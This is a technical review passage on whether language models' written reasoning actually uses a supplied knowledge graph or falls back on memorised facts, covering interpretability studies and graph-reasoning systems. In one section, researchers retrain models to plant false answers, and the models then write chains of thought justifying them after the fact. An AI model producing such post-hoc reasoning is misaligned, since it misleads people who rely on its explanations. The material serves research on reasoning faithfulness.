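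A high rate of steps that look necessary isn't clearly a good sign, since Gemini and Nemotron got most of these questions wrong. An unsure model may change its answer after any edit, which would make its steps look necessary. A fault in the program that reads the answers would have the same effect, and the researchers had found one in another task, on news topics. It had put Claude's accuracy at 27% and made 73% of its steps look necessary. After they corrected the program, accuracy was 86% and only 3.5% of the steps looked necessary. They attribute Gemini's low medical score to wrong conclusions, not to a reading fault.

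A low rate is hard to interpret too. The model still has the question, so it can work out the missing step again. The Orvane chain shows how a faithful explanation could score zero:

```
The founder of Orvane Instruments is Mirel Tasko.
The birthplace of Mirel Tasko is Dunmarrow.
```

If the first sentence is deleted, the second still names the town. If the second is deleted instead, the model can find Mirel Tasko's birthplace in the supplied graph. Neither deletion changes the answer, but the model may have needed to write the founder's name before it could find the birthplace. Deletion tests only whether the answer depends on a sentence once all the steps are written, so it can miss a sentence that the model needed in order to write the later ones.

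Basu and Chakraborty reply to the objection that a chain may contain several routes to the answer. If there are k independent routes, they argue, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so

share of necessary steps ≤ 1/k

On film reviews, only 0.1% of GPT-5.4's steps were necessary. The paper's inequality rearranges to k ≤ 1 / (share of necessary steps), where k is the number of separate routes, so the model could have at most 1,000 routes. The paper instead infers that it would need at least 1,000, which is absurd. Two complete routes are enough to bring the share to zero, because removing any one step leaves the other route intact.

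One of their own results also suggests that steps can collectively affect the answer even when no single step does. On the medical questions, asking for reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 76 points, but removing a single sentence of the reasoning changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

### Unnecessary steps and false reports

How much an unnecessary step counts against a chain depends on what faithfulness requires. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the strict view that each step must be causally relevant, so a step that can be negated without changing the answer doesn't belong in the explanation. The conclusion must also depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must include every critical cause. They ask for sound logic too, though they allow that a faithful account of a bad inference will contain that inference.

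Even so, they don't expect a chain to record every computation. If a model uses a memorised shortcut but writes out a longer method that also influences the answer, they call the chain "lossy, not false". They also acknowledge other researchers' warning that one popular test can overstate unfaithfulness. The test plants a hint and checks whether the model mentions it.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate unfaithful steps from inefficient ones. Let Y be the answer, q the question, S the written steps that logically support the answer and R the rest of the steps. The information that the whole chain carries about the answer splits into two parts:

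I(Y; S, R | q) = I(Y; S | q) + I(Y; R | q, S)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first part comes from the steps meant to support the answer and counts as faithful. The second part is extra influence from steps that shouldn't matter and counts as unfaithful. The same split is made for every step in the chain, and whether the step leads to anything later is recorded separately.

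Under this definition, a model that looks up the Orvane headquarters, finds nothing useful and goes back to the founder has taken a detour. A chain that includes the detour is inefficient but accurate, and it records what the model did more completely than a chain that leaves it out. On mathematics and multi-hop questions, unfaithfulness and inefficiency were only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer isn't good evidence that the chain is faithful or efficient.

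The measure misses the case that matters most here, in which a model recalls its answer and ignores the steps it wrote. The chain then carries no information about the answer beyond what is in the question, so both parts of the formula are zero. The answer adds nothing to the unfaithful total, even though the steps had no part in producing it.

A valid path through the graph is enough to show that the graph supports an answer, however the model found it. Predicting what the model will do when the graph changes requires knowing whether the written steps affected the answer. Deleting a sentence can't show this, because the answer stays the same whether the sentence was an unnecessary detour in the model's reasoning or played no part in it. Separating reasoning from recall requires interventions that change what a step says or what the model has memorized.

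## Why the steps can draw on memory: evidence from inside the model

Besides editing the prompt or the chain, researchers with an open model can record the numbers it computes while answering, switch off parts of it, or retrain it to store false information. The models in these experiments are transformers, which represent each token as a long vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which both add their results to the vector.

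### Copying heads and feed-forward memory

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the token the model is processing. Some heads specialise in copying. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) traces their discovery from "induction heads", which continue a repeated pattern, to "retrieval heads", which copy from long documents. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) gives the usual way to score them. A head counts as copying an answer token if it attends most to the same token in the relevant part of the prompt while the model writes the answer token. Its score is the share of answer tokens it copies, so a head that copies two of the three tokens in "Dunmarrow" scores 2/3. Heads can also attend to the steps the model has already written, so they can copy from a step as well as from a triple.

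A feed-forward network processes one token's vector at a time and can't look at the rest of the prompt. Interpretability research has found that these networks hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, describe the network as a kind of look-up table:

FFN(x) = Σ_j σ(x · k_j) v_j

Here x is the token's vector, k_j is the pattern that neuron j responds to, σ is a function that sets how strongly it responds, and v_j is the vector it adds. If x represents the currency of France, the matching neurons might add vectors that make "euro" more likely. But attention helps build x from the prompt and the steps written so far, so what the network retrieves depends on both.

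### Recall of each fact in a two-hop question

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested whether models recall both facts needed to answer a two-hop question. One of its 4,550 questions is who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice, so the model first has to recall that the company is General Motors. The prompts contained no evidence, and the researchers kept only questions where the model could state each fact separately.

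For each fact, they asked the one-hop question in several wordings and found the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the right answer. They then measured the average activity of these "knowledge neurons":

score = (1/|N|) Σ w_i

where N is the fact's set of neurons and w_i is the activity of neuron i. The table shows how the score changed when the same fact was part of a two-hop question.

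| Change from the one-hop question | Direct answer | Steps, no examples | Steps, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first fact | −10.8% | +11.6% | +17.4% |
| Mistral 7B, second fact | −11.8% | −8.5% | +2.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, first fact | −13.2% | −2.5% | +1.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, second fact | −8.2% | −8.3% | +2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, first fact | −10.8% | +11.2% | +13.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, second fact | −9.0% | +6.2% | +7.3% |

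Activity fell for both facts when the models answered directly. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, it rose above the one-hop level in every case. Without examples, step-by-step reasoning raised activity for the second fact only a little in Mistral and not at all in Llama 2. The researchers suggest that a model without examples often fails to identify which fact to look for next.

The selection method almost guarantees some of this rise, because the researchers chose the neurons by their response to one-hop questions, and written steps turn a two-hop question into a series of one-hop statements.

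They also changed the neurons' activity directly, which showed that these neurons affect the answer and don't merely become active alongside it. Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31–38% of the wrong direct answers. Amplifying the same number of random neurons corrected 3% for Mistral and 1% for Llama 3, but 18% for Llama 2, so about half of Llama 2's improvement wasn't specific to the facts. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero turned 64–92% of correct direct answers into wrong ones, compared with 4–26% for random neurons.

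Zeroing the neurons usually did less damage when the models reasoned in steps. The researchers attribute this to other parts of the model compensating. However, Llama 2 lost 72% of its correct answers with steps and no examples, compared with 64% without steps, even though the researchers write that steps reduced the damage in every case.

In 28–44% of correct direct answers, the neurons associated with at least one of the two facts showed low activity. The researchers call these answers shortcuts. With worked examples, shortcuts made up only 2–11% of correct answers. The classification depends on a chosen threshold and on the assumption that a fact uses the same neurons in every context.

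In a last test, the researchers put a false statement before the question, such as that George Eliot died in Atlanta, and had the models answer directly. The neurons for the true fact, that she died in London, became more active than they did with an unrelated statement. The researchers conclude that contradicting a memory strengthens its recall. However, their unrelated statements were about other people, so just mentioning George Eliot's death might have had the same effect. Under either explanation, an altered triple could prompt the model to recall the fact it replaces, because the triple also names the subject and the relation.

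### Suppressing feed-forward layers

Huang and colleagues studied whole feed-forward layers instead of the neurons for single facts. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they measured the share of neurons in each layer that were active while the model produced an answer. Layers 20 to 29 were more active when the answer contradicted an accurate text passage than when it agreed with the passage.

Both groups of answers in this comparison came from closed-book questioning, so it doesn't quite contrast memory with evidence. The researchers asked each question five times without the passage, took the most common answer, and labelled it by whether it conflicted with the passage. The extra activity may therefore distinguish wrong memories from right ones.

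They then switched off the feed-forward networks in eight of these layers, which made the contradicting answers less likely. This is causal evidence that the layers help produce those answers. The effect on answers that agreed with the passage is unclear because the paper's appendix reports in one place that these answers became more likely and in another that they became slightly less likely.

The full method also trains the model to prefer the passage. The table shows average results for short answers to questions where the model's memory conflicts with the passage.

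| Llama 3 8B with the passage | Matches passage | Matches memory | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 63.4% | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Suppression only | 68.6% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Training and suppression | 69.5% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Training, random feed-forward layers suppressed | 67.7% | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| Training, attention suppressed in the same layers | 68.4% | 6.8% | 9.2% |

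Adding suppression to training cut answers from memory by 0.8 points and didn't change the share of answers that matched the passage. Suppression alone seems to do well, but in another of the paper's tests it lowered the similarity between the model's answers and the passage's answers from 0.81 to 0.63, where 1 is identical. Similarity rose to 0.91 only after training.

Suppressing layers also makes the model worse at answering from memory when there is no evidence. Without the passage, suppression raised the perplexity of the correct answer from 28 to 262, meaning that the model gave that answer a much lower probability. Switching off ten or more layers also sharply reduced the share of answers that matched the passage, so these layers do more than store facts. The altered model would be a poor choice for a graph with missing triples, where a user may want it to fill the gaps from memory.

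Memory had a stronger influence in larger models. On ConFiQA, a benchmark with false passages, the memorisation ratio of unaltered Qwen2.5 models rose from 26% at 0.5 billion parameters to 84% at 14 billion. But only about 41% of the largest model's answers matched either memory or the passage, so the ratio excludes most of its answers.

### Heads with more than one role

These results suggest that attention heads carry the evidence and feed-forward layers carry memory. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier causal work that attributes ungrounded answers to copying heads failing to retain the evidence and feed-forward layers overwriting it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division in models that answer questions about images, where a small set of heads in the upper layers resolved conflicts between the picture and memory.

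Other recent work disputes that individual heads have fixed roles. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) used passages with a single swapped fact to rank heads by how much switching off each one increased the model's use of the evidence. With passages written coherently around the false answer, switching off two of the top four heads reduced that use. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), reviewing this research, notes that changing one head may not steer a model reliably, and that the effects of changing several don't simply add up.

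The lists of heads also depend on the search method. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compared the top 20 retrieval heads in a small Llama model with the top 20 heads that control its overall attention to the context. Only five heads were on both lists. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* adds that a fixed list misses how a model shifts its attention from one token to the next. Heads that copy from the graph in a direct answer may therefore do something else midway through a written chain.

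### Attention to a supplied graph

Few of these studies put a graph in the prompt. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B up to 20 triples and a one-hop question about films, and told it to answer without reasoning. For 5,000 answers, they measured how much more attention the model gave to the answer path than to everything else. They also measured how closely the model's internal vectors for its answer resembled its vectors for the triples on or near the path.

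Wrong answers came with slightly more attention to the path of triples leading to the correct answer (0.18 standard deviations), whereas they should have come with less if the model had overlooked the right triple. Resemblance to the triples was a better indicator of correctness, and was 0.60 standard deviations higher for correct answers. But the path contains the correct answer's name, so a correct answer would tend to resemble those triples even if the model had recalled it from memory.

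Neither measure identifies wrong answers well. A program using both had an AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding surface features, such as the length of the answer and the number of commas, raised it to 0.83. These results are correlational, because the researchers didn't change the model's attention to see whether the answer changed.

### Token-by-token use of the evidence

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, tracked evidence and memory throughout written chains of thought. They ran each question with and without a text passage and recorded the most likely next tokens at every point. They counted tokens that occurred in the passage as evidence, and tokens that were among the most likely without the passage as memory.

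The unmodified models relied more on the passage than on memory when they reasoned, but memory still contributed throughout the chain. After the researchers trained them to prefer answers that copied heavily from the passage, the models used the passage more, began to use it earlier in the chain, and relied less on memory. Training changed their internal vectors for memory tokens a lot but hardly changed those for passage tokens, so the researchers infer that it mainly lowered the models' confidence in their memories.

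That inference comes from comparing patterns of activity without changing them. The labels are also uncertain, because a word that occurs in the passage may still come from memory. But the method measures where in the chain the model begins to draw on memory, which the final answer alone doesn't reveal.

### False memories against misleading cues

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered both the written reasoning and the memory of reasoning models, using questions that each model had answered correctly. To alter the reasoning, they added a sentence to the model's own chain of thought, such as one saying that a reliable expert suggests answer B, and let the model answer again. To alter the memory, they retrained the model to give a particular wrong answer to the question.

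When asked multiple-choice questions directly, the retrained models gave the planted answer about 88–98% of the time, depending on the subject. They gave it far less often when they could reason. The table shows results for 400 questions with short free-form answers. In the last two columns, the cue and the planted memory point to different wrong answers.

| Share of answers captured | Memory alone | Cue alone | Both, same answer | Cue, in conflict | Memory, in conflict |
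|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Both kinds of interference changed answers in every model, so neither the chain nor memory alone determines the answer. Reasoning also often overcame a false memory, since models gave the planted answer at most about a third of the time when there was no cue.

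The rates were lower in larger models, and lower for mathematics and logic than for other subjects. They were higher in distilled models, which learn from another model's written reasoning, than in models trained with reinforcement learning. Because the two groups also differ in their underlying models, the researchers applied further training to the same two distilled models. The next table shows mathematics and logic questions in which the cue and the memory favour different answers.

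| Model and further training | Captured by cue | Captured by memory | Accuracy without interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, none | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% |
| R1-Llama-8B, correct answers only | 39.2% | 31.1% | 78.7% |
| R1-Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% |
| R1-Llama-8B, the same plus forgetting | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, none | 76.2% | 5.9% | 76.9% |
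| R1-Qwen-7B, correct answers only | 73.5% | 7.3% | 75.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 23.1% | 93.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, the same plus forgetting | 29.5% | 20.1% | 92.4% |

The "forgetting" method alternates reinforcement learning with training that makes the model unlearn its memorised answers, so that it can't earn rewards by recalling them. Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes answers depend more on reasoning, and that adding forgetting strengthens this effect. The Llama results are consistent with this, but in the Qwen model reinforcement learning raised the share captured by memory from 5.9% to 23.1%.

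The share of answers that follow the cue is hard to interpret. A high share shows that text in the chain can control the answer, but a model that reasons well should reject an unsupported hint. The researchers count a low share as a sign of stronger reasoning, although it could also mean that the answer depends less on the chain. The Qwen results add to the uncertainty. When the cue and memory conflict, more answers follow the cue on mathematics, but more follow memory on the free-form questions. On those questions, memory even determines more answers in a conflict than it does alone.

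To find where the planted memory acts, the researchers identified the attention heads whose activity best predicted which answer the model would give. In R1-Llama-8B, most were in layers 12 to 16. Replacing the activity of the top 5% of heads with their activity in the original model restored the correct answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for random heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer in 89.5% of cases. This is strong causal evidence that these heads influence the answer, though only for one model on mathematics and logic, and it doesn't fit the idea that only feed-forward layers carry memory. The results show how this retraining affects the answer, but facts learned in ordinary training may affect it through a different mechanism.

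### Three explanations

There are at least three ways written steps could lead a model to answer from memory when it has a graph. The table summarises the relevant evidence.

| Study | Evidence in the prompt | Written steps | What the researchers changed | What they only observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-neuron study | None; one false statement in one test | Yes | Prompt, neuron activity | Shortcuts |
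| Huang and colleagues | Text passage | No | Feed-forward layers | Activity in contradicting answers |
| Li and colleagues | Graph | No | Nothing | Attention and resemblance to triples |
| Long and colleagues | Text passage | Yes | Training | Source of each token |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Yes | Chain, memory, head activity | Preferred answer after each step |

One explanation is that writing steps triggers the recall of related facts. The knowledge-neuron results and the earlier finding that a list of related facts helps a model recall an answer both support this. The interventions on neurons show that recalled facts affect the answer. But the models in these studies had to answer from memory, and none of the studies measured how often recalled facts compete with those in a supplied graph.

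A step taken from memory may also become context for the steps after it. In the French franc example, suppose the model first writes that Paris is the capital of France, a member of the eurozone. The phrase about the eurozone isn't in the graph, but in later steps attention heads can copy from it just as they copy from a triple.

A simple model shows how such slips could accumulate. If each step uses the graph with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that three steps all use it is

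0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

About 14% of chains would then contain at least one step from memory, although any single step comes from memory only 5% of the time.

It is doubtful that the steps are independent, because they share the same question, graph and model. If the subject is famous, the model may rely on memory at every step. Suppose each of the three steps follows the graph on 95% of questions. If the model uses memory either at all three steps or at none, the whole chain follows the graph with probability 0.95. If it never uses memory at more than one step, the probability is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. Assuming independence gives 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, which is close to the worst case.

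A step that relies on memory could also make the next step more likely to do so, which would lower that rate. If a remembered step names an entity that the graph doesn't contain, the next step has no triple to use. Suppose the chance of using the graph is 0.95 for the first step and after any graph-based step, but 0.40 after a remembered one. The second step then uses the graph with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.92.

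This arithmetic does not show that reasoning in steps is worse than answering directly, because a direct answer may also come from memory. A step recalled from memory does not reduce accuracy if it agrees with the graph.

The best evidence that early text keeps its influence through the chain comes from moving the misleading cue. Wang and colleagues found that 23–63% of answers followed a cue at the beginning, depending on the model, compared with 25–70% for a cue at the end. The earlier tests of conflict also showed that models were less likely to accept a contradicting source after stating their own answer. But the cue and the stated answer both name a final answer, which is a stronger influence than one remembered fact in the middle of a chain.

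The remaining explanation is that the model settles on an answer before it writes and then produces steps that justify it. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking for the answer after each step of the chain. In some examples, the planted answer started ahead but became less likely as the reasoning continued, so the steps influenced the answer. In others, it stayed ahead throughout. The earlier finding that deleting a step often leaves the answer unchanged fits this explanation but also has others.

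Retrained models also wrote arguments for the planted answer. Before retraining, R1-Qwen-7B correctly placed the Krebs cycle, a stage of cellular respiration, in the mitochondrial matrix. Afterward, it wrote a chain of thought arguing that the cycle takes place in the space between the mitochondrion's membranes. The researchers call this a post-hoc explanation and found it more often in distilled and smaller models.

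The same chain could instead show a false memory entering the reasoning and leading to the answer. Midway through, the model presents the wrong location as true, and its later steps build on that statement. The retraining, however, further supports the post-hoc account, because it taught the model a final answer to a particular question rather than a fact it could use as an intermediate step.

An experiment with an altered graph could distinguish between the last two explanations. The experimenter would record the model's preferred answer before the first step, find a step that came from memory, replace it with the matching triple from the graph, and let the model continue. If the new answer agreed with the triple, the remembered step had been influencing the rest of the chain. If the model still gave its remembered answer, it had probably settled on it regardless of the steps.

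## Systems that make each step consult the graph

In ordinary step-by-step prompting, the model reads the graph once and can then write anything about it. Several systems instead make each step an operation on the graph. A step may choose which link to follow, condense the triples that matter so far, or write code to be run. GraphWalk's look-up tools also work this way. If the graph has to supply the result of each step, the model has fewer chances to add facts from memory.

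### Searching one hop at a time

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to steer a search through graphs that are too large to fit in a prompt. Later papers often use this system as a baseline.

1. The model picks out the entities named in the question.
2. A program lists the relations attached to those entities, and the model keeps the three most promising.
3. The program finds the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again keeps three.
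4. The model judges whether the paths found so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers from them. If not, the search continues from the new entities, up to a depth of three hops.

One example asks about the majority party in the country where Canberra is. In the first round, the model keeps the relations "capital of", "country" and "territory", which lead to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory.

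With N paths kept and a depth of D, a question takes at most 2ND + D + 1 calls to the model. Each of the D rounds needs up to N calls to choose relations, N to choose entities and one to judge the evidence, and the final answer takes one more. When N and D are both 3, the limit is 22 calls. The average was 14.3 calls on CWQ and 11.2 on WebQSP.

The table shows the percentage of questions that ChatGPT answered correctly.

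| ChatGPT | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no graph | 37.6 | 63.3 | 29.4 |
| Step-by-step, no graph | 38.8 | 62.2 | 28.1 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.1 | 76.2 | 68.7 |

Without the graph, chain-of-thought prompting raised or lowered scores by little more than a point compared with direct answering. Think-on-Graph scored 13 to 41 points higher than either prompt, but it adds both the graph's facts and guided steps. The table doesn't include direct answering with the same graph, so the two effects can't be separated. Much of the gain probably comes from the facts, because it is largest on GrailQA, where the model scored lowest without the graph.

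To see what the model's choices contribute, the researchers replaced them with two programs that keep the relations and entities most similar in wording to the question. With the better program, accuracy on samples of 1,000 questions fell from 58.8% to 51.7% on CWQ and from 76.2% to 66.3% on WebQSP. Step-by-step prompting without a graph scored lower still, at 37.6% and 62.0%. The model's choices therefore help by finding better evidence, but the experiment can't show whether steps improve reasoning from evidence the model already has.

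When the search kept only the most plausible path, accuracy dropped to 30.1% and 46.1%, well below the scores without a graph. An early mistake in the search can evidently make the model less accurate than relying on memory. Canedo's models also did worse when they received the answer path one link at a time.

A variant that uses fewer model calls still lets the model choose the relations, but the program keeps three entities at random. It scored 58.9% on CWQ, 75.8% on WebQSP and 56.4% on GrailQA, so the model's choice of entities seems to matter mainly on GrailQA. The comparison isn't exact, because the variant also leaves the intermediate entities out of the paths. Another table in the paper swaps the two versions' CWQ scores.

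### Whole paths and chains of relations

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *KG-CoT*, take the search away from the language model altogether. They train a small network to score every relation at each step, using a different part of the question each time. The scores then spread through the graph:

e_t = e_{t−1} W_t

Here e_t lists the scores of all entities after step t, and W_t contains the score of the relation between each pair of linked entities. In one example, the question is where the artist behind *Live from Paris* comes from. The album relation scores 0.9, so Shakira gets 0.9. In the next step, "origin" scores 0.8 and "places lived" scores 0.4, so Colombia gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and Los Angeles gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The program then writes out one complete path for each of the ten best candidates and prompts the language model for the answer.

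With these paths, ChatGPT answered 82.1% of WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 76.2% for Think-on-Graph, and needed one call per question instead of about eleven. A model can therefore benefit from a path it didn't find itself. On CWQ, Think-on-Graph did better, with 57.1% compared with 51.6% for KG-CoT. The ten candidates included a correct answer for 91.4% of WebQSP questions but only 72.5% of CWQ questions, so the language model often had no right path to choose. KG-CoT also benefited from training its small network on questions with known answers, which Think-on-Graph doesn't need.

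The ablations in *KG-CoT* vary the amount of evidence. Accuracy on WebQSP rose when the number of candidates increased from five to ten and hardly changed at fifteen. Adding more paths for each candidate made little difference. None of these tests holds the paths fixed while varying how the language model reasons about them.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, use the language model to guide the search but prevent it from discarding entities. Their main example is the question of which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for Best Actor. The graph lists 97 winners. If a search keeps only three of them, it misses every director who worked only with the other 94.

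Their system chooses only relations, here "winner" and then "worked with". It leaves the actors as unknowns in a database query, which returns the directors who worked with any of the 97. A second chain follows the nationality relation, and the system keeps only the directors it finds to be American. Earlier systems often relied on the model's memory to check such conditions, so a model might wrongly recall that Tom Hooper, who is British, is American.

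The table shows what happened on CWQ as the researchers removed one part after another, using GPT-4.1-mini.

| Version | At least one right answer | F1 | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.0% | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| No chain for conditions | 60.3% | 52.0 | 49.8 |
| Also no backtracking | 57.2% | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| Also no filtering of candidates | 48.2% | 42.8 | 29.8 |

Without the second chain, the model filters the candidates from memory, and accuracy falls by 6.7 points. The drop is a good reason to check conditions against the graph, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the steps, because the full system looks up facts that the reduced version has to recall.

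The large fall in the grounding score results partly from how the score is defined. An answer gets 1 if graph operations produce it, 0.5 if the model uses its memory to filter candidates from the graph, and 0 if it comes from memory alone. Removing the second chain moves questions from 1 to 0.5, even when the answer stays the same.

### Different steps with the same triples

To isolate the effect of the steps, every version must receive the same triples. *CoTKR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this by placing a second language model between the graph and the model that answers. This rewriter receives 30 triples and turns them into text. One version writes a single summary, while the other alternates between stating what information is needed and summarising the triples that provide it.

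One question asks for the units of area in the measurement system that uses volts per metre for electric field strength. The single summary included the International System of Units but no unit of area. The alternating version identified the missing fact in its second round and listed the square metre and square kilometre.

In the next table, Llama 3 rewrites the triples and ChatGPT answers. GraphQuestions is another set of questions about Freebase.

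| What ChatGPT reads | GrailQA, any right answer | GrailQA, all right answers | GraphQuestions, any | GraphQuestions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facts | 28.91% | 20.14% | 35.87% | 22.09% |
| The triples themselves | 57.76% | 44.73% | 55.03% | 41.63% |
| Single summary | 57.55% | 46.80% | 54.95% | 40.75% |
| Alternating reasoning and summaries | 58.33% | 48.65% | 53.19% | 43.17% |

The facts mattered far more than how the rewriter presented them. The researchers tried three rewriters and two answering models. On GrailQA, alternating steps beat the single summary in all six combinations, by 0.5 to 2.8 points for finding any right answer and 1.5 to 3.9 points for finding all of them. On GraphQuestions, alternating steps lowered the share of questions with any right answer by 1.3 to 1.8 points when ChatGPT answered and raised it by less than a point when Mistral did.

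Steps therefore seem to help most with listing every correct answer. But neither measure penalises extra wrong answers, so a text that mentions more entities could score higher without better reasoning. The paper's best results, such as 61.51% and 52.67% on GrailQA with the same two models, come after further training that favours rewrites leading to good answers. Only the alternating version received this training, so those gains can't be attributed to its steps.

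### Steps that a computer can run

Some of the same researchers went further in a later paper. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *KG2Code*, write the supplied graph as Python code, with a node for each entity and an edge for each triple. The model then completes a program that finds the answer. For the Orvane question, it might write the following:

```
# Step 1: find the founder of Orvane Instruments
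founders = [b for a, b, link in graph.edges(data=True)
            if a == "Orvane Instruments" and link["relation"] == "founder"]
# founders: ["Mirel Tasko"]

# Step 2: find the founder's birthplace
towns = [b for a, b, link in graph.edges(data=True)
         if a in founders and link["relation"] == "birthplace"]
# towns: ["Dunmarrow"]
return towns
```

The lines that start with # are comments, which the computer ignores. If the graph listed another birthplace and the model wrote "Dunmarrow" in the comment from memory, the program would still return the town in the graph. Grounding could fail only if the model wrote a remembered answer into the code itself.

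The paper compares several methods on the same subgraphs, which have up to 100 triples. One method is *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), in which the model searches the graph and generates triples to fill apparent gaps. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5 Mini.

| GPT-5 Mini | WikiWebQuestions | LC-QuAD 2.0 | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 43.8 | 32.0 | 9.7 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 61.3 | 58.8 | 5.6 |
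| Step-by-step prompt | 67.9 | 66.9 | 1 |
| KG2Code | 75.1 | 73.6 | 1 |

The paper labels the third method "Direct Prompt", but its instruction asks for a chain of thought before the answer, so ordinary step-by-step prompting beat both hop-by-hop search systems. This is not very surprising, because when the whole subgraph fits in the prompt, a search that discards relations can only lose evidence. Think-on-Graph is meant for graphs that don't fit. The paper doesn't test truly direct answering, and GPT-5 Mini would probably have reasoned before answering anyway.

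A closer comparison comes from training Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions in two formats. One version read the triples as text and wrote ordinary steps, while the other read the graph as code and wrote comments and code. The code version scored higher on WikiWebQuestions (78.3 against 72.4) and on LC-QuAD 2.0 (79.3 against 76.0).

KG2Code runs the program and, if that fails, takes the answer from the last comment. Using only the comments, it scored 76.1 on LC-QuAD 2.0, almost the same as ordinary steps, so nearly all of the gain there comes from running the code. On WikiWebQuestions, it scored 75.3 with the comments alone, so about half of the gain remained without running the code.

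The two routes also complicate the paper's ablation. The researchers removed one part at a time and compared each reduced version, which could use only one route, with the full system's score of 79.3. The table instead compares each version with the full system restricted to the same route.

| LC-QuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | Full system, same route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples as text instead of code | 76.6 | 76.1 (comments) | +0.5 |
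| Comments without code | 73.2 | 76.1 (comments) | −2.9 |
| Code without comments | 64.4 | 68.6 (running the code) | −4.2 |

On this comparison, presenting the graph as code brings no benefit if the program doesn't run. The code and the answer in the comments are each better when the model writes both code and comments. Of the tests in these papers, the last row comes closest to removing written reasoning while keeping the evidence the same. But even without comments the model writes its program in several steps, so the 4.2 points measure the value of explaining those steps in words.

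Running the steps also doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers and attributed 12% to choosing the wrong relation. For example, a program that looked up the Orvane chief executive's birthplace would run without error and return Castrel. In another 40%, the subgraph lacked some of the right answers or the facts needed to reach them, so no reasoning over that subgraph could have corrected these errors.

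### When the graph lacks the answer

These systems usually answer from memory when the graph lacks the evidence they need. If Think-on-Graph reaches its depth limit without enough evidence, the model answers from memory alone. About 20% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers came from memory alone, and another 7% combined memory with the graph. In the Canberra example, the graph has no "majority party" relation, but the search finds that Anthony Albanese is Australia's prime minister, and the model can then supply his party from memory.

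If the chain-of-relations system can't check a condition in the graph, the model uses its own memory to filter the candidates. If the system finds no candidates, the model answers step by step from the question alone.

Falling back on its comments raised KG2Code's F1 on LC-QuAD 2.0 from 68.6 to 79.3 and reduced the share of questions without an answer from 17.6% to 1.7%. The comments may reflect the supplied triples or the model's memory, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

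The benchmarks reward these fallbacks because a wrong answer usually costs no more than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's memory is right with probability p, answering from memory earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 0, guessing pays whenever there is any chance of being right. With c = 1, it pays only if the model is right more than half the time. ChatGPT's step-by-step accuracy without a graph was 62.2% on WebQSP and 38.8% on CWQ. If the questions that reach the fallback were typical, answering from memory would gain points on WebQSP and lose them on CWQ. In practice, those questions are probably harder than average.

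Liu and colleagues propose multiplying F1 by their grounding score. On WebQSP, without a graph, GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 of 47.7 with a direct prompt and 46.4 with a step-by-step prompt, and the combined measure reduces both to zero. But because the measure multiplies two averages, it doesn't show whether the grounded answers were the correct ones. Two systems that each ground half their answers and answer half the questions correctly would both score 0.25, even if one is right only when it uses the graph and the other only when it uses memory.

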